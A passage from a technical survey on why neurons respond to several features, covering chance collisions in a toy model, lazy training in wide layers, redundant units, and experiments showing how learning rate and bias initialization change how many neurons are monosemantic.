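- If the signs differ, the overlap is negative, the output ReLU turns it into zero, and neither feature feels any push. The researchers call this a benign collision.
- If the signs agree, interference shrinks w_ik at the rate w_ik·w_jk² and w_jk at the rate w_jk·w_ik². They call this a malign collision, and usually the larger weight survives it.

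With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, the larger shrinks at a rate of about 0.29 and the smaller at about 0.38. As the smaller weight disappears, its feature's vector gets shorter. This lowers the feature's threshold, so its weights on other neurons can grow again. The feature then moves to another neuron if it still has a nonzero weight there.

A mixed neuron is therefore what remains when the largest weights of two features land on the same neuron with opposite signs.

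### Counting the collisions

By symmetry, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. Half of these collisions have opposite signs, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of lasting collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac12 \;\approx\; \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

To test this, the researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts about 64 mixed neurons in the narrowest network and about 4 in the widest. The number of mixed neurons followed the n²/m trend, and the factor of one quarter was also fairly accurate. Lecomte later wrote on the forum that every weight in these trained networks was either 0 or close to 1 or −1, so the features had lined up fully with the neurons.

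It is a little surprising that the formula works at m = n. Three or more features often start out on the same neuron at that width, and the formula counts three features on one neuron as three pairs. Same-sign collisions also send features off to other neurons, where they can meet new partners. A different count shows why these complications can cancel. Treat each neuron as two places, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight. Interference stops two features from staying in the same place, so the n features end up in n different places out of 2m. If chance alone picks the places, the one opposite a given feature is occupied with probability (n − 1)/(2m − 1), and the expected number of shared neurons is

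$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2(2m-1)}$$

For 256 features and 256 neurons this is again 64. Those 64 neurons carry two features each, 128 carry one, and 64 carry none, so half of the features share a neuron even though a quarter of the neurons are unused.

### What each view predicts for a wider layer

If a shortage of neurons is the only cause of sharing, and something else lines features up with neurons, a layer with m neurons and n = 1,000 features should have only as many mixed neurons as are needed to fit all the features. With at most two features per neuron, that is n − m, which falls to zero once the width reaches 1,000. The table compares this with the number that chance produces.

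| Width m | Mixed neurons the layer needs | Mixed neurons expected by chance | Features on a mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 750 | 250 | 333 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 25 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5% |

The last two columns describe the trained layer if the chance account is right. Their first two rows extend the formula to layers with fewer neurons than features, a case the experiments did not cover.

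If scarcity causes mixed neurons, they disappear at a definite width, but if chance causes them, the curve passes smoothly through m = n. An experimenter who knows n could look for that difference.

Widening the layer helps under both accounts, but removing the last neurons mixed by chance takes a very wide layer. The expected number of mixed neurons drops to one only at a width of 250,000, and an even chance of having none requires about 360,000 neurons, by the same arithmetic that makes shared birthdays likely in a small group. *Incidental polysemanticity* concludes that matching the number of neurons to the number of features is a demanding but feasible cure for superposition, while a width near the square of the number of features is much less realistic.

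If a small amount of mixing is acceptable, however, the chance account is fairly encouraging. At ten neurons per feature, 95% of the features have a neuron to themselves, and 25 of the 975 neurons in use, or about one in forty, are mixed.

These figures hold n fixed, but the previous section gave reasons to think that a wider layer represents features that a narrower one ignored. If n grows in proportion to m, the fraction of mixed neurons stays constant. If n grows as the square root of m, the number of mixed neurons stays constant and their fraction shrinks. Chance collisions could therefore persist in layers that always have more than enough neurons for the features they represent.

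### If features sometimes appear together

The training inputs never contain two features at once. A commenter on the forum predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero, if each feature appeared independently with some reasonable probability and training went on long enough. Lecomte agreed that the result depends on features never appearing together, but thought this assumption fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features very rarely do. He expected the winner-take-all process to dominate most of the time. Both wanted an experiment that varied how often features appear together, but the post doesn't include one.

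By a rough estimate, the result of such an experiment would depend on how common the features are relative to λ. Suppose each feature appears in a fraction p of the inputs, at strength 1, and few are present at once. A positive overlap between two directions causes an error whenever either feature appears alone. A negative overlap causes an error only when both appear, which is rarer by a factor of about p. Training therefore pushes against opposite-sign sharing too, but only about p times as strongly as against same-sign sharing. Late in training, the pressure that turns a feature's largest weight into its only weight is a small multiple of λ. If p is much larger than λ, a benign collision should behave like a malign one, and one of the two features should leave the shared neuron while it still has weights on others. If p is much smaller, the collision should survive.

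On this estimate, the commenter is probably right about networks with weak penalties. With λ at 0.00001, as in the simulation of the contest, even features that appear once in a thousand inputs would have time to separate. Lecomte's expectation is more likely to hold when penalties are strong or features are very rare.

Longer training, however, may not do what the commenter hoped. Once a feature's weights on all other neurons have reached exactly zero, tilting its direction by a small angle α towards an idle neuron lowers the error in proportion to α² but raises the penalty in proportion to α. For small enough angles, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so plain gradient descent leaves the feature where it is. Only noisy training steps could carry it over this barrier.

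Features that often occur together cause a different kind of mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) studies sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of Lecomte's model. They are wide autoencoders with a limit on activity, and researchers train them on another network's activations to separate its features. The paper traces their polysemanticity to this co-occurrence, which it distinguishes from correlation. Two independent features that each appear in 90% of inputs are uncorrelated but appear together in 81%.

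When two features of strength 1 are both present, a layer with one neuron per feature has a total activity of 2. A single neuron whose output direction points halfway between the two features can produce the same output with an activity of 1.41. If the features nearly always occur together, merging them reduces the sparsity penalty by more than it increases the error. So in a layer with a sparsity penalty, features that never occur together can share a neuron without increasing the loss, and sharing lowers the loss for features that almost always occur together. The loss most clearly favors separate neurons for pairs between these extremes.

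### Where the neuron axes come from

The same commenter asked why the model needs an L1 penalty. Without it, two features with opposite signs on one neuron would still not increase the loss, and the commenter expected every neuron to be highly polysemantic. Lecomte agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature. But without the penalty the neuron axes are arbitrary, and only the angles between feature directions matter. In the best solutions, when there are enough neurons, these angles are all at least 90°, and he thought it was unclear whether that should count as polysemanticity.

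In the model, the penalty therefore both aligns features with neurons and keeps the resulting collisions in place. The post acknowledges that L1 penalties are not very common in practice and are not the main reason neuron axes matter in modern networks. It suggests studying the same competition with nonlinear activation functions or with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations.

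*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, the 2024 workshop version of the work, finds through theory and experiments that random noise in the neurons' activity can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. The type of noise must matter. Normally distributed noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution in every direction, so in a linear hidden layer it does not make plain gradient descent favor the neuron axes.

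Other noise does distinguish them. Suppose that random noise moves each neuron's activity up or down by a fixed amount σ. A feature on one neuron then always has a readout error of size σ. A feature spread over four neurons, with weight ½ on each, has the same average squared error, but its error reaches 2σ on one input in eight. If a negative overlap has already pushed an output down to −1.5σ, the ReLU removes all of the noise for the single-neuron feature but lets some through for the spread-out one. This kind of noise can therefore favor concentrating a feature on one neuron without any explicit penalty, and once features are concentrated this way, two of them can end up on the same neuron.

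### Negative activations and hidden ReLUs

The model's neurons can take negative values, unlike most of the neurons that researchers complain about. If the hidden layer applied a ReLU, the feature with weight −1 would produce zero activity and disappear. Two features with positive weights on the same neuron would each trigger the other's output, which is the malign case. The original mechanism therefore stops working with a hidden ReLU unless something else distinguishes the features.

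Another commenter raised the related point that a demonstration with a nonlinear hidden layer and more neurons than features would be more principled. Lecomte replied that the penalty had fully aligned the features with the neurons. That rules out a rotation as the source of the mixed neurons, but it doesn't show whether the same collisions would still occur with a ReLU.

The post does propose another way for a collision to be harmless, which is for context to show which feature is present, as in the earlier example of Python code and romance novels. Take a ReLU neuron that fires at strength 1 for both dogs and airplanes, and a second neuron c that equals 1 when the text is about animals and 0 otherwise. A later layer can compute

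$$\text{dog} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h + c - 1), \qquad \text{airplane} = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - c)$$

If h and c are both 1, this gives a dog and no airplane, and if only h is 1 it gives an airplane and no dog. If h is 0, both outputs are 0. The shared neuron causes no error as long as dogs appear only in texts about animals and airplanes only in other texts.

The count would hardly change. Suppose that the features divide equally between two such contexts, and that training keeps every collision between features from different contexts. There are n²/4 pairs of features from different contexts, and each pair collides with probability 1/m, so the expected number of collisions is again n²/4m. With many contexts it rises towards n²/2m. The dependence on width therefore does not require the trick with signs, but this argument relies heavily on the assumption that training preserves these collisions, and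 the post leaves this version to a working note.

### Telling chance from scarcity in a trained network

Shi and colleagues judge that the work establishes the mechanism in stylized settings and observes it in trained models, but they say nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from scarcity, rotation or accidents of training. *Incidental polysemanticity* raises the same question, and also the question of whether the final weights are enough to tell these causes apart or the training history is also needed.

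Repeating the training from different random weights should help distinguish chance from the capacity theory of Scherlis and colleagues. If chance decides which features share a neuron, the pairs should change from run to run. In the network with 256 features and 256 neurons, each run should have about 64 mixed neurons, but two runs should have only about 0.12 pairs in common on average. In the capacity theory, a feature's importance and sparsity determine whether it shares a neuron at all, and features of middling importance should share in every run. Which of them share a particular neuron may still vary, so the runs should be compared by their lists of sharing features.

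When mixing is incidental, a change in training might remove it without widening the layer and, at least in the toy model, without reducing performance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* calls for measuring the tradeoff between reducing mixing and preserving performance in real networks.

One proposal in the original post is to duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same signal, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and continue training. The aim is for each copy to end up with one of the two features. In the toy model this should work only about half the time, because the overlap between the two features is negative, so nothing pushes them towards different copies and the noise determines where each one ends up. Repeating the operation on the neurons that remain mixed would halve their number each time. In a layer with 1,000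 features and 1,000 neurons, eight rounds would reduce the expected number of mixed neurons from 250 to about one. This would add roughly 500 neurons in total, whereas widening the whole layer in advance would take about 249,000 extra neurons to get the same result.

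## Third view: wide layers spread each feature over many neurons

Both earlier accounts depend on something aligning features with individual neurons. If training instead spreads every feature across the whole layer, adding neurons cannot separate the features and may make each neuron harder to interpret. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found signs of this in small image classifiers.

### Reading a wide layer one neuron at a time

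They trained convolutional networks with different widths m in the last hidden layer, then visualized single neurons with the image-adjustment method from the first section and the whole layer with an activation atlas. To build the atlas, they recorded the layer's activity for every training image, placed similar patterns close together on a two-dimensional map, and divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid. They then averaged the patterns in each cell and adjusted an image until the layer's activity pointed in that average direction. The two methods differ only in the target, which is either one neuron's axis or a direction in which many neurons are active together.

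On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, networks with 20 and 2,048 neurons both reached 99.0% accuracy. In the narrow network, randomly chosen neurons produced digit-like images that were about as readable as that network's atlas. In the wide network, the single-neuron images were not interpretable, but the atlas showed more detail. It had separate regions for 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop and 7s with a crossbar, none of which appeared in the narrow network's atlas.

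The researchers then shifted MNIST images sideways by every possible distance. Accuracy was 96.0% at width 20 and 96.8% at width 2,048. In the wide network's map, each digit formed a ring, and position on the ring matched the size of the shift. The narrow network did not clearly encode the shift. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they widened every layer, and accuracy was 83% at width 64 and 82% at width 2,048. The wide network's atlas separated cars by colour and left-facing horses from right-facing ones, but its individual neurons were again less readable.

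Gilboa and Gur-Ari saw no sign of a small set of clean neurons among the 2,048, and the layer's activity was not sparse. They also made an atlas of an untrained network. It had no clusters and no interpretable images, so the structure in the trained atlases came from training.

This evidence comes from judging images by eye, for a few random neurons and two widths per dataset, and nobody counted features per neuron. The visualization method may also treat wide layers differently. Its score multiplies the target neuron's activation by a measure of how closely the layer's activity aligns with that neuron's axis, with a floor of 0.1. If half of a layer's neurons are equally active, the alignment is about 0.32 with 20 neurons but 0.03 with 2,048. Below the floor the measure has no effect, so in a wide layer the procedure initially doesn't penalize images for activating other neurons. That could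 explain part of the difference in readability, but probably not all of it, since maximizing one neuron's activation alone has produced readable images in larger networks such as InceptionV1.

### Testing the extra information on a new task

Gilboa and Gur-Ari tested whether the extra detail was usable by training networks on one task, freezing them, and retraining only the final linear classifier on another.

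In one experiment, fully connected networks first learned to tell how far a digit had moved sideways, and a new classifier then had to name the digit. The networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 hidden layers of 250, which kept the number of parameters about the same. Accuracy on the first task barely depended on width, but accuracy on the second rose steeply until the width reached 784, the number of pixels in the image. At that width it matched the accuracy of a linear classifier trained directly on the pixels, and beyond that it rose more slowly. Part of the gain therefore reflects a bottleneck in the narrow networks, as the researchers acknowledge. The narrow networks were also much deeper.

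The other experiment used photographs of aquatic mammals, fish and flowers. Convolutional networks learned to tell these three groups apart, and the new classifier had to name the specific kind, such as beaver or dolphin. Wider networks again did about the same on the first task and clearly better on the second.

A linear classifier can therefore use the extra information. It is less clear whether training created that information, because a wide layer of random neurons also passes on much of its input, and the researchers used an untrained network as a control only for the atlas.

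### Why neurons in a very wide layer may keep their random mixtures

Gilboa and Gur-Ari link their findings to the theory of very wide networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer and one output,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k^\top x)$$

where the weights a_k and w_k start as random numbers whose typical size does not depend on m. The factor 1/√m keeps the output from growing with width. Gradient descent changes w_k in proportion to a_k x/√m, so each neuron's activity changes by an amount of order 1/√m. Each change has the sign of the neuron's own a_k, so after multiplication by a_k they all push the output the same way. Together they change it by about

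$$m\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m} = 1$$

With 10,000 neurons, each neuron's activity changes by about 1%, which is enough to change the output completely. Researchers call this lazy training.

A lazy neuron keeps roughly the mixture of features it started with. If there are 100 equally strong features, the largest of a neuron's random weights typically accounts for only about 7% of the squared length of its weight vector. No weight changes enough to start the contest described in the previous section, in which the neuron with the largest weight for a feature takes it over.

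The layer as a whole can still learn. In the example, the activity vector has a length of about 100 and moves by about 1, but almost all of that movement is along the direction (a₁, …, a_m) that determines the output. The vector's projection onto this direction starts at about 1, so the change is about as large as the projection itself. Gilboa and Gur-Ari therefore propose that learned features may lie in the small subspace used by the classifier, which has at most ten of the layer's 2,048 dimensions on MNIST. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) likewise argues that negligible changes in individual neurons add up across a wide layer, and proposes a way to recover features from them.

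Gilboa and Gur-Ari offer this explanation tentatively, and they did not measure how far their neurons moved during training. They expected a fully lazy network to have an uninterpretable atlas, because its activity would stay close to its random starting state. Their wide networks had interpretable atlases, so those networks were probably not fully lazy.

### Width alone does not make training lazy

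The scale of a network's output matters as well as its width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reproduces an experiment that shows this, in which a network of 200 neurons was trained to imitate a target network of three. When the researchers multiplied the output by 0.1, the weight vectors grew and gathered around the three target directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the weight vectors hardly moved, even though the error fell. The size of the initial weights has a similar effect. In an example from the review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), a network's hidden weights learned to point to the four types of input when the initial weights were small, but pointed in arbitrary directions when they were large.

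Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied networks as their width goes to infinity. With the standard setup, the default in PyTorch, training is stable only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and it then becomes lazy. They proposed a different scaling of weights and learning rates, the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer keep learning features at any width. On a word-embedding task, the lazy limit left the names of American cities and states in essentially random positions. In the feature-learning networks, the two groups separated more clearly as the width increased.

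Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, compared several scalings in three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the standard setup, the first layer's activity in wide networks stayed close to its initial values. The maximal update parametrization was the only scaling under which the features both changed substantially and stayed varied.

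Infinite-width results do not establish what happens at ordinary widths. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the standard setup is still dominant and that networks trained with it do learn features. It suggests they do so because real networks have finite width and are trained with larger steps than the theory allows. The random-rotation test from the first section also showed that some trained networks align features with their neurons.

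These results cast some doubt on the CIFAR-10 comparison by Gilboa and Gur-Ari. They set the learning rate to 1/m, where m is the width, so the network of width 2,048 took steps 32 times smaller than the network of width 64. This scaling leads to lazy training in the infinite-width limit. Some of the loss in readability may come from the learning rate and not from width itself. The MNIST comparison avoids this problem because both networks used a learning rate of 0.01.

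### Wide layers that do learn features

Neurons that move far from their random start do not always end up with one feature each. The result can depend on the nonlinear function. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) showed this in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, using layers of 500 neurons and three classes of input, scaled so that training was not lazy. With ReLU neurons, three neurons represented one class each, and the other 497 responded in much the same way to every class. With sigmoidal neurons, whose activity levels off at a maximum, every neuron in one experiment responded to two or three classes, although there were far more neurons than classes. Changing the target outputs changed which combinations appeared. The networks used a form of regularization that depends on the size of the dataset, which is uncommon in practice.

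Mixing can also speed up learning. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, trained ReLU networks to list the properties of objects, where some properties applied only in one of three contexts. The networks formed groups of neurons that were each active in two contexts, rather than a separate group for each context, and other groups cancelled the resulting errors. The researchers conclude that this happens because such reuse lowers the loss faster, and they found that more contexts and more hidden layers strengthened this tendency.

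Some wide layers do develop many clean neurons. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons on data from 25 clusters, where the correct output depended on a different input direction in each cluster. They called a neuron specialized if its weights lay almost entirely in the plane spanned by one cluster's center and its predictive direction. They also checked whether more than half of a specialized neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. The last column below multiplies the two percentages.

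| Nonlinear function | Active neurons | Specialized (% of active) | Mostly fire for their cluster (% of specialized) | Both (% of active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 66 | 10 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 46 | 36 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 96 | 42 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 72 | 41 |

ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated functions, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. Random weight directions produced essentially no specialized neurons, so training must have pulled the specialized neurons towards single clusters. The remaining neurons are not necessarily polysemantic, since the firing measure covered only specialized ones. The data also had unusually clear clusters, and the researchers did not vary the width.

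Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified ReLU network with very small initial weights, every neuron turns towards a single cluster early in training. The neuron's random starting direction determines which cluster, and all clusters are equally likely. With 4,096 neurons and 25 clusters, about 160 neurons would turn towards each cluster. So in this setting, widening the layer mostly adds more neurons for the same clusters.

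### Copies and idle neurons

In *Frivolous Units* (2019, revised 2020), Casper, Boix and colleagues measured how many neurons in wider image networks were dispensable. They scaled networks from a quarter to four times their normal width and counted two kinds of unit.

- **Prunable units** are ones the network can lose with little effect. The researchers removed random sets of units and recorded how many they could remove while at least 80% of the predicted labels stayed the same.
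- **Redundant units** are ones whose activity is a weighted sum of other units' activity. The researchers counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activity and treated the rest of the units as redundant.

In an untrained network, doubling the width should double both counts. In the trained networks, each count more than doubled in all but two cases: redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. Suppose 50 of a layer's 100 units are redundant, and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.2. The wider layer then has 110 redundant units, and the number of non-redundant units has increased by only 80%, from 50 to 90.

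The initial weights influenced whether prunable or redundant units appeared. In AlexNet networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the variance of the initial weights shifted the growth from prunable to redundant units. In small networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest initial weights led to the most redundancy. This is consistent with the 200-neuron experiment, in which a small output scale let many neurons converge on three directions.

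Copies and idle neurons complicate measurements of how polysemanticity changes with width. Suppose every neuron in a layer of 20 responds to three features. If widening the layer to 2,000 neurons makes 100 copies of each, every neuron still responds to three features. If it adds 1,980 idle neurons instead, only 1% of the neurons are polysemantic, but the working neurons have not changed. An experimenter therefore needs to count features per working neuron and report how many of those neurons are copies.

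Neither measure gives that count. If one neuron responds to A + B and two others respond to A and to B, the first is redundant, but it is a mixed neuron, not a copy. Any two of the three determine the third, so the measure also cannot identify which one is redundant. Similarly, a layer can keep working after neurons are removed at random because many are idle, because there are copies, or because each feature is spread over hundreds of neurons.

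Whether extra neurons carry new features seems to depend on how much more the task requires. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) examines the last hidden layer of image classifiers. In a layer of 512 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 randomly chosen neurons were enough to keep the training error near zero and to reconstruct the rest of the layer almost perfectly, so the layer contained roughly five interchangeable groups. Such groups appeared only when the researchers penalized large weights and trained until the error on the training data reached zero. A ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, showed no such redundancy, and its training error was still about 8% with 8,192 neurons in that layer. Its extra neurons were presumably still adding useful features, as the scarcity view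 predicts.

Widening may instead leave the proportion of mixed neurons unchanged. In theories of wide networks that learn features, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from a distribution that does not depend on the width. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, found that the distribution of neurons' inputs was very similar across widths in image networks, even after training had changed its shape. If the same holds for what the neurons respond to, a wider layer has more clean neurons and more mixed ones in the same ratio. This would apply only to training of a fixed length. On ImageNet and language modelling, narrower networks diverged from wider ones as training went on. The collision model from the previous section also falls outside this theory, because its penalty has to shrink as the layer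 widens, which makes the competition between neurons last longer.

Casper and colleagues tested whether units in wider networks are harder to interpret. They generated images that maximized the activation of eight random units per block, and counted images with smaller differences between adjacent pixels as smoother and therefore more interpretable. They compared ResNet18 networks at a quarter and four times the normal width. The narrow network's images were clearly smoother only in the last of four blocks (p = 0.001). In Inception-v3, the narrow network had smoother images in some modules and rougher ones in others. The result in ResNet18's last block is consistent with Gilboa and Gur-Ari, who also looked at a late layer. But smoothness is a crude measure, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars can still produce a smooth image.

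## Does training find one neuron per feature when there is room?

If neurons respond to several features only because a layer has too few neurons, then a layer with more neurons than features should have one feature per neuron. If chance also matters, some pairs of features should still share a neuron. If wide layers spread features across neurons, most neurons should be mixed. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this on a small network in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* and got both single-feature neurons and heavily mixed ones at the same width, depending on how they trained it.

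### Recovering 512 features from 64 numbers

Each input starts as a list f of 512 feature values. A value is zero with probability 63/64 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so an input contains eight features on average. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list into 64 numbers, from which the network has to recover all 512 values:

$$x = Pf, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,h$$

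The vector b holds one learned constant, or bias, per neuron. Training minimizes the squared difference between y and f. The number of neurons m can take any value, because the input always has 64 entries and the output 512.

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the neurons themselves formed the narrow layer. Here the narrow layer comes before the neurons, so the features already overlap when they reach them, however wide the neuron layer is. If each feature's direction in the input has length 1, two random directions overlap by about 1/8, and projecting the input onto one of them picks up interference of about 0.2 from the other features. A feature has an average strength of 0.5 when present, but it is absent from 63 inputs out of 64. A weak signal is therefore nearly always interference, and the network does better if it ignores weak signals, which a linear map can't do. Shi and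 colleagues review the general result that a single linear decoder needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of features present at once, while roughly linear growth is enough for nonlinear sparse optimization.

The researchers also used two other tasks. In one, the network had to output a different random compression of the same features into 64 numbers. In the other, the features could be negative and the network had to output their absolute values.

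### A score for single neurons

To score neuron i, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature j alone at strength 1 and recorded the neuron's activity a_ij. The score is the strongest of these responses divided by their sum:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_j a_{ij} + \delta}$$

The tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores ½. The researchers called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, meaning its responses to all other features total at most about a thousandth of its main response. The cutoff is arbitrary, but many neurons in the trained networks scored almost exactly 1.

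A neuron that never fires scores 0, so it counts as not monosemantic. A neuron affected by two features can still score 1, because the test presents features one at a time. For example, if a neuron has a bias of −0.4 and a weight of 0.3 for a second feature, that feature cannot activate the neuron alone, but it does change the neuron's activity when the first feature is present.

### What happened as the layer widened

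The researchers trained networks with widths from 16 neurons to well beyond 512. The final loss fell with width until there were more neurons than features, and then almost stopped improving. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature and then fell.

The number of monosemantic neurons and their fraction of the layer diverge because the number of features is fixed. In the cleanest run with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. That makes 513 monosemantic neurons, about half the layer. Sampling neurons at random would therefore suggest that half the layer is mixed or idle, although searching by feature would find a monosemantic neuron for 99% of the features.

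Jermyn and colleagues caution that the falling fraction may partly reflect limited training time. In the largest networks, the number of monosemantic neurons was still rising after the loss had levelled off. The effect was stronger when some features were much rarer than others. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−1.1), the rarest of 512 features appears about 950 times less often than the most common one, so learning it takes a long time and hardly changes the loss.

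Longer training would probably raise the fraction of clean neurons, but keeping it constant as width grows would require more and more clean neurons per feature. A second neuron for the same feature does help, because it can bend the output at a different point. A single ReLU neuron has one bend, and in the trained networks it output zero until the feature strength reached about 0.4. A second neuron added a bend at about 0.8, so the output could rise steeply through the doubtful range between the two and then follow the true value. Each further bend should reduce the error by less, which leaves little reason for a fourth or fifth neuron.

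The width sweep included networks whose biases started near zero and networks whose biases started near −1. The second group had more monosemantic neurons at every width relevant here, including below 512 neurons, where a large fraction were already monosemantic. The researchers say this did not increase the loss, even when features outnumbered neurons, but in their own comparison the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse at 256, 384 and 512 neurons. The losses were indistinguishable between 16 and 128 neurons, and above 512 the more monosemantic networks did better. The researchers tentatively suggest that networks mix features in a neuron because they have too few neurons, which agrees with the scarcity view.

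A wider layer also takes more computation. The researchers tried to offset this by keeping only a fixed random subset of the connections. Removing even a modest share of them raised the loss so much that an ordinary dense layer did better for the same amount of computation. A likely reason is that a neuron needs many of the 64 inputs to tell one feature from the rest. If it receives only a quarter of them, the overlaps between feature directions double in relative size. A fixed random pattern may be a poor way to choose the connections, since *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* later reported less interference when a network spread the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons.

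### The same loss with very different neurons

Jermyn and colleagues repeatedly trained a layer of 1,024 neurons on data with 512 features, which left two neurons for every feature. The biases always started near zero, and only the learning rate changed between runs. All the runs reached nearly the same loss. At high learning rates, most features ended up with their own neuron, which had a moderately negative bias. At low learning rates, many neurons had a small positive bias and fired for most of the features.

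These mixed neurons don't look like the result of chance, because two features that happened to start on the same neuron would give it two meanings, and these neurons have hundreds. They look more like the third view's spread-out features, except that the layer has only twice as many neurons as features and the same training procedure can also reach the clean solution. The researchers could not work out what algorithm the most mixed networks use.

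They suspect that the clean and mixed solutions are separate minima of the loss, with no path of equal loss between them. If such a path existed, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept drifting after the loss levelled off, but when features were equally common, it mostly settled. This evidence is indirect, since they did not search for a path between two trained networks, and they hold the belief weakly. Runs with high learning rates also reached slightly lower losses, so part of the apparent tie may be a small failure of slow training to reach the better solution.

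In the toy network, lowering the learning rate alone, at a fixed width, made neurons harder to interpret. Gilboa and Gur-Ari also lowered the learning rate as they widened their CIFAR-10 networks. The optimizer and task are different, so the toy result doesn't prove that the learning rate caused theirs, but it makes that explanation more plausible.

### Starting with silent neurons

Clean neurons had negative biases, so the researchers tried to produce clean neurons by starting training with negative biases.

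- **Silence every neuron.** They shifted all initial biases by −1. The typical input to a neuron at the start has a size of about √ε, where ε is the frequency of each feature, or 1/8 in the standard setting. A bias of −1 therefore keeps every neuron off.
- **Let the biases creep back.** Silent neurons receive no gradient, so training would stall. A weak decay applied only to the biases moves them slowly towards zero until some neurons begin to fire.
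- **Stop the decay.** They switched it off for the second half of training, so that the final network is a minimum of the original loss.

With this method, the 1,024-neuron layer ended up mostly clean at every learning rate tested. The starting bias mattered little as long as it was more negative than about −√ε. In that range, 30–50% of neurons were monosemantic, or 0.6 to 1 monosemantic neurons per feature. The number dropped quickly for biases closer to zero.

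A plausible explanation is that a neuron with a very negative bias at first fires only on inputs that match its random weights unusually well. Training then adjusts the neuron using only those inputs, which strengthens its response to whichever feature they have most in common. A neuron with a bias near zero fires on about half of all inputs from the start, so hundreds of features shape its weights.

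Later theory supports a link between bias and selectivity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that a neuron in a sparse autoencoder aligns only with features whose frequency falls within a range set by its bias. It also finds that strong features are easier to recover than weak ones. Jermyn and colleagues' method gives all neurons the same starting bias and decay, which may be why it is fragile. When features were very rare, the biases decayed before the network had learned much, and the neurons ended up more polysemantic. Slower decay helped but required longer training.

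### The 65 neurons that stay mixed

Even the cleanest of these networks kept a small group of neurons that had positive biases and responded to many features. With 64 input numbers there were exactly 65 of these neurons, whatever the learning rate. There were 33 with 32 input numbers and 130 with 128.

Jermyn and colleagues multiplied P by the group's incoming and outgoing weights to get the group's overall effect on the 512 features. The result was close to a projection matrix, with singular values that were either zero or between 0.99 and 1.03. The group therefore passes a faint copy of the whole input to the output. For a single feature, the group's contribution rises in almost a straight line, with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16. One would expect slopes of about this size, because the diagonal entries of a rank-64 projection add up to 64, which averages 0.125 over 512 features.

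This faint copy lowers the loss because a clean neuron outputs zero below its threshold, while the best guess for a feature with a weak signal is slightly above zero. A small slope added to every output corrects this error.

The researchers did not know why there is one neuron more than the input has dimensions. A counting argument seems to explain it. Suppose that all the neurons in the group are active, and let W_in, W_out and b now stand for the weights and biases of the group alone. Its contribution is

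$$W_{\text{out}}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\,x + W_{\text{out}}\,b$$

The positive biases keep the neurons active, but the network has no output bias to cancel the constant W_out b, so W_out b must be zero. To pass on 64 independent numbers, W_out needs rank 64. With 64 columns, a matrix of that rank sends no nonzero vector to zero. With 65 columns, it sends exactly one direction to zero, and b can lie along it. The network therefore needs at least one more neuron than it has inputs, which matches two of the three counts exactly and the third to within one neuron.

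None of the three views explains why these neurons are mixed. The network uses them for a computation that treats all features alike, and by the counting argument their number depends on the size of the input, not the width of the layer. Widening the layer makes them a smaller share of the neurons but does not remove them.

With 512 features and 1,024 neurons, the researchers found 65 mixed neurons, which is only coincidentally close to the 64 predicted by the collision count n²/4m. The predicted neurons would carry two features each, and their number would not change with the size of the input.

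### Common features and absolute values

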